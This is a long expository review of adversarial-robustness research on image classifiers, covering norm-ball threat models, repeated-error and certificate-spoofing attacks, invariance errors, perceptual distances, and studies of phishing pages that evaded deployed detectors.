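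Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, described how a kind of robust accuracy could be useful in the case of the glasses. Suppose attackers can test a pair only by walking up to the entrance, where each failure may get them arrested. The share of people who could get in by wearing such glasses is then a sensible measure of security, because attackers will be reluctant to try if it is low. But if they can buy the same system and experiment at home, they can find out in advance who will get through. The share then reflects how hard it will be to recruit a suitable person, which is a much weaker obstacle. Even in the first case, a defender would need to know the system's accuracy against patterned glasses, which are plainly visible, rather than its accuracy within a norm ball.

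### Waiting for an ordinary error

An attacker may not need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the classifier to get one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was open to this, since all of them made some errors on unmodified test data. If the error rate is r and each input is an independent draw from the data distribution, then

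$$P(\text{at least one error in } n \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1 - r)^n$$

At 95% clean accuracy, the error rate r is 0.05, and an attacker who tries 20 inputs has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. An attacker who can also add perturbations needs fewer tries. At 70% robust accuracy, 30% of inputs are either misclassified already or have an adversarial example within the budget. An attacker with ten starting points then has a 97% chance that at least one will work, provided the attacker can find the perturbation. To keep that chance to 1%, a defender would need robust accuracy of about 99.9%. The advertising network with a single advertisement to place has only one starting point, so its chance is 30%.

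This calculation depends on the 20 inputs being independent. If they are near copies of one photograph, the classifier will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong, and in the extreme case the chance of an error stays at 5%. The calculation also assumes that any error will do and that a failed try has no consequences for the attacker. For a spam or malware filter, r should be the share of malicious inputs that the filter lets through, which may differ from its overall error rate. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Gilmer and colleagues found people on Twitter who had fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, apparently without any knowledge of machine learning.

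A defence that lowers clean accuracy therefore makes the test-set attack easier, and Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences did so. Adversarial training raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks from 4.8% to 12.7%, which raised an attacker's chance of finding an error in 20 independent tries from 63% to 93%. Newer methods have narrowed the gap, but the same attacker would still have a 78% chance against the 2026 Lipschitz network with 92.7% clean accuracy.

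Mangal and colleagues deny that this loss is inevitable. If inputs with different labels are far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust, although they acknowledge that it may be hard to find by training. For now, a designer who adopts a robust model often has to accept more errors on unperturbed inputs. That trade is worthwhile if attackers will perturb a fixed input, but not if they will just try many inputs. If attackers can do both, the undefended network may still be the easier target, because small perturbations can defeat it on almost every input.

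### Finding one error and repeating it

Gilmer and colleagues say we should assume that anything that raises test error makes a system less secure. They also suggest that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a subsection of the same paper. He argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by many models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces one point for each image and perturbation size. These points have no volume, but undefended models misclassify most of them, and an attacker can compute them directly.

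He also thinks designers should choose between clean and robust accuracy by estimating how often attackers will be present. The paper reproduces an evaluation by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow that compares three models in this way. One model, trained with adversarial logit pairing, was a better choice than the undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using small perturbations. The third model was not the best choice at any share of attackers, although it was more robust than the undefended model and more accurate on clean images than the logit-pairing model. The 7.1% threshold depends on results from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack could change it.

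In his 2019 paper, Goodfellow worked out what happens when an attacker can repeat an error. With an error rate of r, finding one mistake by the test-set attack takes 1/r tries on average. The attacker can then submit the same input again and again, and a fixed model will keep getting it wrong. Over m submissions, the error rate under attack is approximately

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

An attacker needs about 50 tries to find an image that a CIFAR-10 classifier with 98% clean accuracy gets wrong. If the attacker may submit 10,000 images, the remaining 9,950 can all be copies of that image, which brings the overall error rate to about 99.5%. To keep that rate down to 5%, the classifier would need a clean error rate of roughly one in 10,000, and even that would not be enough if the attacker could make more submissions. Goodfellow concludes that neither certificates nor better clean accuracy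 can stop this attacker, as long as the model is fixed and makes any errors.

His example of a system where this matters is a detector of faked images. It may be right 99% of the time, but someone who wants to damage a politician can upload many different fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones get through. One success is enough, because the attacker can then spread that image widely, and having passed the detector makes it more believable.

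Repeated attempts are much less useful to an attacker who needs a specific mistake. Goodfellow roughly estimates the chance of a particular wrong label by dividing the ordinary error rate r by the number of classes. With ten classes and an error rate of 2%, getting that label takes about 500 tries. In speech recognition, where an attacker may want the system to transcribe one particular sentence, ordinary errors are almost no help. Such an attacker has a real reason to construct a perturbation. But many security filters have only two outputs, so any error that lets a malicious input through is the one the attacker wants.

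Randomising the model's answers doesn't solve the problem either. If the correct class is not the most likely answer for some input, the model will be wrong on that input at least half the time, and the attacker can keep submitting it. Goodfellow proposes models that keep changing after deployment. In his simplest version, the classifier remembers every input it has seen and declines to answer if one comes back. That stops exact repetition, but an attacker can add a little noise to each copy, and one who has a copy of the model can collect thousands of different mistakes in advance. A spam filter built this way would also decline to classify repeated copies of a legitimate message, which may go to many people. Goodfellow offers this classifier as a toy example and reports no experiments with real attackers.

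The disagreement with his co-authors is therefore about remedies. Reducing ordinary errors makes the first mistake harder to find, which may be enough when each attempt is expensive or when the attacker needs a new mistake every time. When the attacker can reuse a mistake freely, the defender must also prevent reuse. Average accuracy within a norm ball doesn't measure the attacker's chance of eventual success in either case.

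### Whether small-perturbation robustness is still necessary

Many researchers accept that real attackers aren't confined to the norm ball, but still regard robustness within it as necessary, though not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-ball threat model "highly limited", but think a model that isn't robust within the ball will "almost certainly" not be robust under more realistic threat models. Mangal and colleagues similarly call l_p robustness a minimal requirement for security-critical uses.

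Let A be the set of inputs that a real attacker could submit in place of a given original, and let B be the norm ball around that original. The argument depends on B lying inside A. If it does, every adversarial example in B is also available to the real attacker, so a model that fails in the ball also fails in practice. This is true for the pirate with a video file, because anyone who can crop and re-film a boxing match can also change its pixel values slightly.

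Mangal and colleagues observe that the norm-ball threat model is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because attackers can usually produce inputs far outside the ball, so robustness within it isn't sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this by attacking a robust digit classifier while leaving the digits readable. The threat model is too strong because reaching every point in the ball takes complete control of the input, which many attackers lack. Someone standing in front of a camera can't set each pixel, and someone writing a malicious PDF can't safely remove keywords. Failures at points the attacker can't reach do no harm, so robustness throughout the ball isn't necessary.

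Limited control may still be enough for an attack, however. The advertising network controls its own advertisement but not the rest of the page, yet Tramèr and colleagues found a single perturbation that worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement they tried. This supports Carlini and colleagues' "almost certainly" as a rule of thumb for attackers who can edit digital images. Some of the other evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Mangal and colleagues list attacks with glasses, T-shirts and patches on stop signs to show that a lack of robustness is a security problem. Those changes are easy to see, so they are weak evidence on whether a defender has to stop tiny ones.

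A system may also be secure without classifying every perturbed input correctly, because it can decline to answer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that allows this. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any picture, made by any method, that human judges unanimously call a bird or a bicycle. The model may abstain, but a single confident mistake counts as a break. To rule out models that always abstain, a defence must classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly. It wins the main prize only if it remains unbroken for 90 days. A model that abstained whenever someone altered a picture slightly could win, even though it would not be locally robust, because its answer would change within the ball. Small perturbations still matter in this contest, since the model must either classify the perturbed images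 correctly or abstain.

The rest of the system may provide protection too. Human review helps when someone notices a mistake, as with a disputed traffic ticket. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them, and may use them to pass suspicious files to the right experts. But if a detector confidently labels a malicious file harmless, a reviewer may not see it unless someone has another reason to check.

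Extra sensors make an attacker's task harder but don't remove the weakness. Apple's Face ID combines an ordinary picture of the face with a depth map and a heat map, so perturbing the picture alone may not be enough to fool it. Gilmer and colleagues give this as an example of a defence outside the classifier, but also cite a report that hackers had defeated it. A voice assistant can also announce each command it receives, so that someone in the room may notice a command that nobody there gave.

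A defender can limit repeated attempts by limiting queries. If a model has 95% accuracy on clean inputs, an attacker with three independent tries has a 14% chance of finding an error. A social network could approximate such a limit by banning users who upload prohibited pictures. But an attacker with ten accounts gets 30 tries, three per account, and a 79% chance. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the model, or on a similar one, may need only one live attempt, so the number of attempts the defender sees is a poor guide to how many the attacker has made.

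Ad blockers have almost none of these protections. They run on the user's computer, so anyone can copy one and test attacks on it without limit. They also have to decide within moments, with nobody checking the result. Tramèr and colleagues call this essentially the worst threat model for a visual classifier. An ad blocker that relies on appearance alone needs robustness to small changes, but a car that can stop safely when a sign is missing, or a bank that has a clerk examine doubtful cheques, may not.

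## Experiments with attacks that the norm ball does not cover

Training a network to resist changes inside a norm ball would do more for security if the network also learned to resist changes outside it. To test whether it does, researchers have taken models with high robust accuracy, altered the inputs in ways the ball does not cover, and counted the errors. They have also shown altered images to people to check whether the ball contains only harmless changes.

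### Distance and human judgement

If an image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every black value white and every white value black. Most people would call it the same picture, but each value has changed by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 32 times an l_infinity budget of 8/255. The l_2 length of the change is √3072, or about 55.4, the largest possible distance between two images of this size.

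In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) show that photographs of a dog and a horse fooled a network after a slight rotation and shift. In each photograph, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values changed, at least one of them by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The l_2 length of each change was at least 15.8, about nine times the maximum possible under an l_∞ limit of 8/255.

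In their own experiment, they looked for the opposite failure, in which two images are close in norm but people see different things. They recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform and asked each to label 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial examples designed to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images at a similar distance designed to fool both. The networks were the robust ones that Mądry and colleagues published.

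For the l_0 test, a member of the team altered 75 MNIST digits in a photo editor while watching the network's predictions, trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784. For the other two norms, Sharif and colleagues ran gradient attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs per norm. They steered each attack towards images with either high or low structural similarity (a standard score of how alike two pictures look) to the original. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

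| Distance from the original | Images | Unaltered | Designed to fool the network only | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0: 4–5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2: 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_infinity: 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-altered digits were wrong but confident, rating their certainty at 4.2 out of 5 on average. They saw a different digit rather than a damaged one. With the altered photographs, confidence fell to about 3, so many people were probably guessing.

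These distances are larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. An l_infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the common 8/255, and an l_2 distance of 6 is twelve times the radius of 0.5 often used for certificates. Sharif and colleagues accept that a smaller threshold might make it impossible to mislead people, though it might also exclude some real adversarial examples. Their study therefore shows that a norm can't separate noise from a change of content at these distances, but not that a budget of 8/255 is too large.

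Other experiments measured perceived similarity more directly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty observers picked the five images closest to a source from a set of up to twenty. Their choices were consistent with one another but did not match the ranking by l_1 distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment on when people just notice a difference. No norm matched their judgements, and neither did structural similarity. The closest norm, p = 3, fitted only loosely and is rarely used in attacks. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected people's scores for the visual fidelity of adversarial images and used them to assess fifteen existing measures that might replace the norms.

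### Backgrounds, lines and rotations

Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network to resist l_infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, and many other researchers had failed to break it within that limit. This made it the obvious model to test with attacks outside the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues removed the limit and required only that the digit stay readable.

The first attack could make any change to pixels more than two steps from the nearest bright one. The network's robust accuracy against it was 0%. The second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and repeated this until the network made a mistake. It needed no access to the network's parameters or training data, and the median number of queries was six. If all digits were equally vulnerable, a median of six would mean that roughly one random line in nine succeeds.

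Gilmer and colleagues did not find the first result surprising, since nobody had trained the network for such changes. They add that a norm ball large enough to contain the altered backgrounds would also contain images of other digits, so a model robust throughout that ball would have to give different digits the same label. Enlarging the ball therefore cannot fix this weakness, and they expect it to remain even as robustness within norm balls improves.

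Small rotations and shifts are a milder test, closer to what happens when someone holds a camera at a slight angle. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) that state-of-the-art networks were vulnerable to them. Adding transformed images to the training data gave relatively little protection. Methods based on robust optimisation, the min-max approach behind adversarial training, helped much more, as did combining the network's outputs on several versions of the input.

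In these experiments, gradient attacks also failed to reliably find the worst rotation or shift, although they work well in a norm ball. An attacker can instead try a grid of values, since only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, describe the whole change. A defender who tests only with gradient attacks may therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

Both the min-max method and certificates can therefore work for other kinds of change if the designer specifies them in advance. According to *GSmooth* (2022), earlier deterministic proofs for simple geometric changes performed poorly on realistic images, and two groups then extended randomised smoothing to rotation and translation. Their proofs depend on convenient mathematical properties of those transformations, and *GSmooth* aims to cover more complicated ones. A proof for rotations still does not cover other changes, such as a line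 drawn across the image.

### Spoofed certificates

An attacker who leaves the norm ball can, in principle, make a certified classifier give a wrong answer and certify it, because a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) tests whether this can be done with images that still look natural.

Their method, the Shadow Attack, replaces the norm limit with three penalties. It looks for the perturbation δ with the highest score:

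$$\text{score} = L(\theta, x+\delta) - \big(w_1 A(\delta) + w_2 V(\delta) + w_3 D(\delta)\big)$$

The penalty A discourages a large average change in any colour channel. V, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, so penalising it keeps the change smooth. D discourages unequal changes to red, green and blue. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the strength of each penalty. Together, the penalties favour soft lightening and darkening, which people tend to overlook even when its norm is large.

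To obtain a certificate from randomised smoothing, an attacker must make the base classifier give the same wrong label to nearly all noisy copies of the image. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore computed the loss over 400 noisy copies and searched for a change that pushed all of them towards one wrong class. The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A version limited to grey changes succeeded 98.5% of the time. The next table compares the average certified radii.

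| Images | Noise σ | Radius for natural images | Radius for attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a defender who trusted inputs with large certificates would on average have trusted the attack images more than the natural ones. The result is weaker on ImageNet, where the attack images had clearly smaller radii than the natural ones at the two higher noise levels. Rejecting inputs with small radii would stop some of the attacks there, but it would also reject many natural images because the radii overlap. The attack may have been stronger with a wider search, since Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes per ImageNet image to save computing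 time.

They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks certified with interval bounds. With an l_infinity budget of 2/255, the larger networks gave certified wrong labels for 50% of attack images on average, and certified correct labels for only 46% of natural images. With a budget of 8/255, the figures were 33% and 29%. These percentages follow from the error rates in the paper's table, but the paper's text gives a conflicting success rate of about 15% for the smaller budget.

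These certificates are all true, and they mislead only a system that treats a certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with the input. Ghiasi and colleagues use examples to support the claim that the images look natural, but they don't report a test on human viewers like the one in 2018.

### Invariance errors

All the attacks so far make a model give a wrong answer without changing the input's correct label. A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct label has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Since nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, this step removes most changes smaller than 0.5, which gives the classifier excellent l_infinity robustness.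 But it also removes grey strokes with pixel values below 0.5. If someone adds such strokes to a 1 so that people read it as a 4, the classifier still answers 1.

Jacobsen and colleagues also built a geometric example in which testing for either kind of error misses the other. The classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. It measures the distance from the centre but ignores ten of the dimensions, and it still scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points. Invariance errors exist only for points on the inner sphere, where an attacker can stretch just the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which changes the correct answer but not the classifier's output. Ordinary adversarial examples exist only for points on the outer sphere, where an attacker can shrink the other coordinates and stretch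 the ignored ones so that the point stays on that sphere but the classifier labels it "inner".

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, developed the experiments on real digits. To turn an 8 into another digit with few pixel changes, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized all the training digits with other labels. They picked the version closest to the 8, perhaps a 3, and marked the pixels where the two differed strongly. Some of these differences, such as the strokes that close the left side of an 8, change which digit it is, while others only make a line thicker. The algorithm therefore grouped the marked pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used an image-generating network to choose the result that looked most like a real 3. Successful images differed from their originals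 by about 26 pixels on average.

For l_infinity, the algorithm moved each pixel towards its value in the target digit, as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. All of them agreed on the label for 98 out of 100 untouched digits. The automated attack changed the label people gave in 55% of cases under l_0, 21% under l_infinity with a budget of 0.3, and 37% with a budget of 0.4. The researcher working by hand changed it in 26% of cases at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. For the l_0 images, the earlier paper reports a stricter figure of 48%, counting only images where at least 70% of viewers agreed on the new label.

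The next table shows how often three networks agreed with people, counting only the images that people gave a new label. The second network had adversarial training with an l_infinity budget of 0.3. The third, Binary-ABS, is another defence with high reported robustness.

| Change to the image | Undefended network | Adversarially trained | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| l_infinity, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
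| l_infinity, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The robust networks did worse in every row, but the samples are small. Each attack used 100 images, and the success rates leave only 21 in the second row and 37 in the third. The choice of undefended network also matters. The undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the l_0 images and none of the l_infinity images, so using it for the comparison would shrink the l_0 gap and remove the l_infinity gap.

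More persuasive evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way with budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget rose, the networks resisted ordinary adversarial examples better, but their labels matched people's less often on the l_infinity invariance images. The increase in invariance errors also extended further beyond the training budget than the protection did. A network trained with a budget of 0.3 had very little resistance to ordinary attacks at 0.4, whereas one trained with 0.2 made more invariance errors than an undefended network on images altered by 0.3 or more.

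They also tested a certified model from Zhang and colleagues, who had proved that it gives the original test label throughout a ball of radius 0.4 for 87% of test digits. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that radius, including the failed attempts, the model gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The correct label changes within the ball, so the accuracy theorem of Mangal and colleagues doesn't apply here, and the 87% figure doesn't measure how often the model is right.

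A budget can therefore be too large as well as too small. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label. Adversarial training with a budget above ε* teaches the network to ignore a change that alters the correct label. If the budget is below ε*, the network may still fail on larger changes that don't alter the content, such as the shifted stripes. A single budget can avoid both problems only if every harmless change is smaller under the norm than every meaningful one.

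Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how such a network can still score well on ordinary test digits. Let z be +1 or −1 at random, and let each input contain a number x₁ = z/2 whose sign is the correct label. A change of just over 1/2 can flip that sign. The input also contains x₂, which equals +1 or −1. In the world at large x₂ has almost nothing to do with the label, but in the tidied dataset used for training and testing it nearly always equals z. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is accurate on this dataset, and no perturbation of size up to 0.99 can change its answer. It is therefore almost perfectly robust by the usual measure, but its answer is wrong whenever someone flips the sign of x₁, since that changes the true label.

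MNIST may contain patterns that survive large perturbations and help classify its own digits, but are much less useful for digits in general. One example is the number of bright pixels, which survives pixel changes of 0.4 and is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8 because the digits are centred and of similar size. Adding rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

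How far the problem extends beyond digits depends on the budgets in use. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness in balls of substantial size. In their ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an l_2 distance of 19. Current ImageNet certificates cover radii of about 1 or 2, so a model can meet them and still respond to the swap. CIFAR-10 is closer to having the problem, because some researchers have tried to train for l_infinity budgets of 32/255, which is more than the distance that misled most people in the 2018 study.

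### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

If norms measure similarity badly, a designer could define the ball with a better distance, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one aligned with the correct labels is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance, anyone could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. A designer who had an aligned distance therefore wouldn't need adversarial training.

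An imperfect distance could still be better than a norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. The adversary may make any change within a fixed LPIPS distance, whatever its norm. This is meant to defend against attacks the designer hasn't foreseen, since slight warping, recolouring and pixel noise may all be small under LPIPS.

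The paper compares LPIPS distances with people's judgments of how visible the changes were in adversarial examples from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two of the attacks searched within an LPIPS budget, and the others used l_infinity changes, l_2 changes, changes to the JPEG encoding, warping and recolouring. When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image network, its distances had a correlation of 0.94 with people's judgments. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports a much worse result for distances between networks' internal representations, which did not match the point where people first notice a difference. Both results may be right, because a distance can rank attacks well by their overall visibility and still give the wrong threshold for a single image.

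Any distance computed by a neural network is itself vulnerable to small perturbations, the problem it is meant to address. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with two images, one of which is closer to a reference according to both people and the metrics. An imperceptible perturbation often reverses a metric's ranking, while people's ranking stays the same. A ball defined by such a metric may therefore exclude images that look identical to the original. And if its radius is small enough to exclude visible changes, it also excludes the visible lines that Gilmer and colleagues drew across digits.

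### When robustness carries over

Robustness in one norm may guarantee very little in another, as the conversion of certificates between norms showed. Any protection beyond that guarantee depends on what the network happens to learn, so only experiments can show whether it exists.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that defences against one type of perturbation sometimes make a model more vulnerable to others. They proved that a trade-off between robustness to different types must exist in a simple statistical setting, and saw similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained against several attacks at once were generally less robust to each attack than networks trained against that attack alone. An MNIST network trained on l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks together had a robust accuracy of only about 50%.

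Part of the trouble was gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors. The network resisted l_infinity attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients showed that it was less resistant to the other two types than it had seemed. Tramèr and Boneh reduced accuracy further by mixing types of perturbation within a single attack.

*Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports a more favourable result. It plots how a model's accuracy declines as the perturbation grows and finds l_infinity training "surprisingly effective" at improving robustness in other norms. This doesn't contradict Tramèr and Boneh's comparison, because a model can be much harder to fool than one with ordinary training and still be less robust than one trained specifically for the norm being tested. A defender who can use only one kind of adversarial training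 may still gain robustness to several kinds of pixel noise.

Later work has tried to reduce the trade-off. *RAMP* (2024) combines adversarial training with useful information from ordinary training, and reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness, both for single norms and for several at once. This improves the defense against attackers who might use any of a few norms, but leaves open how well the models resist attacks that no norm describes.

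*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that models hardened against l_infinity changes still fail on small rotations and shifts, and that attackers keep inventing methods that are hard to write down as a formula, such as patterned glasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects. It argues that considering any single type of perturbation with a simple definition is probably not enough. A defender who wants to know how a model will perform against an unforeseen attack should therefore keep some types of perturbation out of training and use them only for testing.

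Mangal and colleagues accept that nobody can define semantic similarity formally, but see this as a reason to study norms and call l_p robustness the "bedrock" of robustness to other changes. Tramèr and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from the same difficulty, saying that pursuing l_p robustness may be futile as a way to achieve general robustness. The experiments support Mangal and colleagues when the new change is also faint noise spread over the pixels, but even then the gain is uneven. For rotations, altered backgrounds and drawn lines, a defender has to train and test against those changes directly. Once the perturbation budget is large enough to change what people see, more l_p robustness makes the model worse at changing its prediction when the correct label changes.

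## What is seen in deployed systems

Laboratory attacks show what can fool a classifier but not what attackers do, so researchers have also examined inputs that reached deployed systems, questioned the people who run those systems, and searched records of past incidents. The most detailed evidence concerns phishing, in which criminals build web pages that imitate a well-known brand to steal visitors' passwords.

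### Phishing pages that got past a commercial detector

At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, people from industry repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The team included researchers from Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations.

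They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. Neural networks compare a screenshot of the page with stored pages from many brands, and output a confidence score that the page is imitating one of them. The detector treats the page as phishing if the score is high and as harmless if it is low, since a page with a low score may belong to an unfamiliar brand. Pages with scores in between go into a queue for staff to inspect by hand.

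In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages fell into the uncertain range of the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that have been around for decades. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* includes screenshots of 100 evasive pages, with tricks such as blurred logos, stretched logos, background patterns and company names in an altered style. The team saw no sign that anyone had used gradients.

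That finding is about how attackers search, whereas the norm ball limits how much they change the input. An attacker can look for a tiny perturbation without computing a gradient, and a slightly blurred logo might lie inside a generous l_2 ball. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which reports laboratory attacks, describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. The phishing pages are evidence against the norm-ball threat model mainly because the phishers designed whole pages and made changes that anyone could see.

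The queue is also a poor place to look for skilled attackers, because it holds pages the detector is unsure about, whose makers have only partly succeeded. Someone with a good optimisation method would try to lower the detector's confidence until it treated the page as harmless, and then no member of staff would inspect it. Inspecting screenshots can also miss such attacks, because a person wouldn't notice an imperceptible change to a logo. A small sample doesn't rule out a rare method either. If 3% of pages were gradient-based, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

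Apruzzese and colleagues show only that phishers can get past a modern detector without using gradients. They write that attackers may still compute gradients, and they call proof that attackers never do a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that nobody can supply.

A much larger collection supports this. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands, using addresses reported to an industry clearing house between July 2021 and July 2023. They retrained seven published detectors on the same reference images and ran them on these pages. The detectors did markedly worse than on the curated datasets their designers had used.

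The team examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages lacked a login form, which one stage of a detector needs to find. Others had logos that the networks confused with harmless ones. Many failures involved simpler changes, such as removing the logo or recolouring it. One page displayed "FACEBOOK" in capitals and a different font. These failures show what defeats a detector, but they don't establish that the phishers meant to defeat it. The phishers may never have encountered these seven research models, and a page without a logo may just be careless work.

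Ji and colleagues also altered the logos themselves, using material from 110 popular websites. Visible changes and gradient-based perturbations both seriously degraded the logo-based detectors, and the perturbations transferred between detectors. These models are therefore vulnerable to small changes, but a phisher who can delete the logo has little reason to exploit that weakness.

### Whether phishers need invisible changes

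Draganovic and colleagues studied phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector in late 2022. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude, even though a phishing page also has to fool a person, which might give attackers a reason to prefer imperceptible changes. The researchers showed screenshots to 126 people without mentioning phishing, so that the participants would be no more suspicious than usual. Most participants recognised some of the pages easily, but a few well-made ones deceived nearly everyone, including people who worked in IT.

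Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, compared evasive pages with ordinary phishing. Their 470 participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual. All of them judged genuine pages. Half also judged ordinary phishing pages, while the other half judged pages that the team had altered to evade its own detector and some of the evasive pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected.

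The team tested four changes to phishing pages: a row of small images at the foot of the page, typing errors in the text, a password box that shows what the visitor types, and a new background image. Only the typing errors made a page easier to recognise as phishing. People tended to overlook a new background, although it changes far more pixels than a misspelt word. The size of a change under a norm is therefore a poor guide to whether the page will arouse suspicion, which is what a phisher needs to avoid.

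The pages real phishers made were easier for people to spot than ordinary phishing pages. The changes that evaded the detector may have made the pages less convincing to visitors, though the phishers may also just have been less careful. An attacker whose changes make a page look suspicious could gain from subtler or even invisible ones, but many phishers evidently manage without invisibility.

### What an attack costs

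A phisher attacks a whole system, and the classifier is only one part of it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The top layers stop high-volume attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, but the system uses deep networks mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which layer caught a message, or even that machine learning was involved.

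This makes it harder for an attacker to estimate gradients by querying the model. It also hampers an attacker who submits many inputs and waits for an error, because they need to see which inputs get through. The white-box attacker assumed in the robustness literature has neither problem.

Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries. The third case study, a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, shows that this leaves out time. Contestants could query the detector but not see inside it, and the team that needed the fewest queries won. That team used 320 queries and was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal might well prefer to use more queries and finish sooner. The contest's scoring gave contestants a reason to save queries that a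 criminal may not have.

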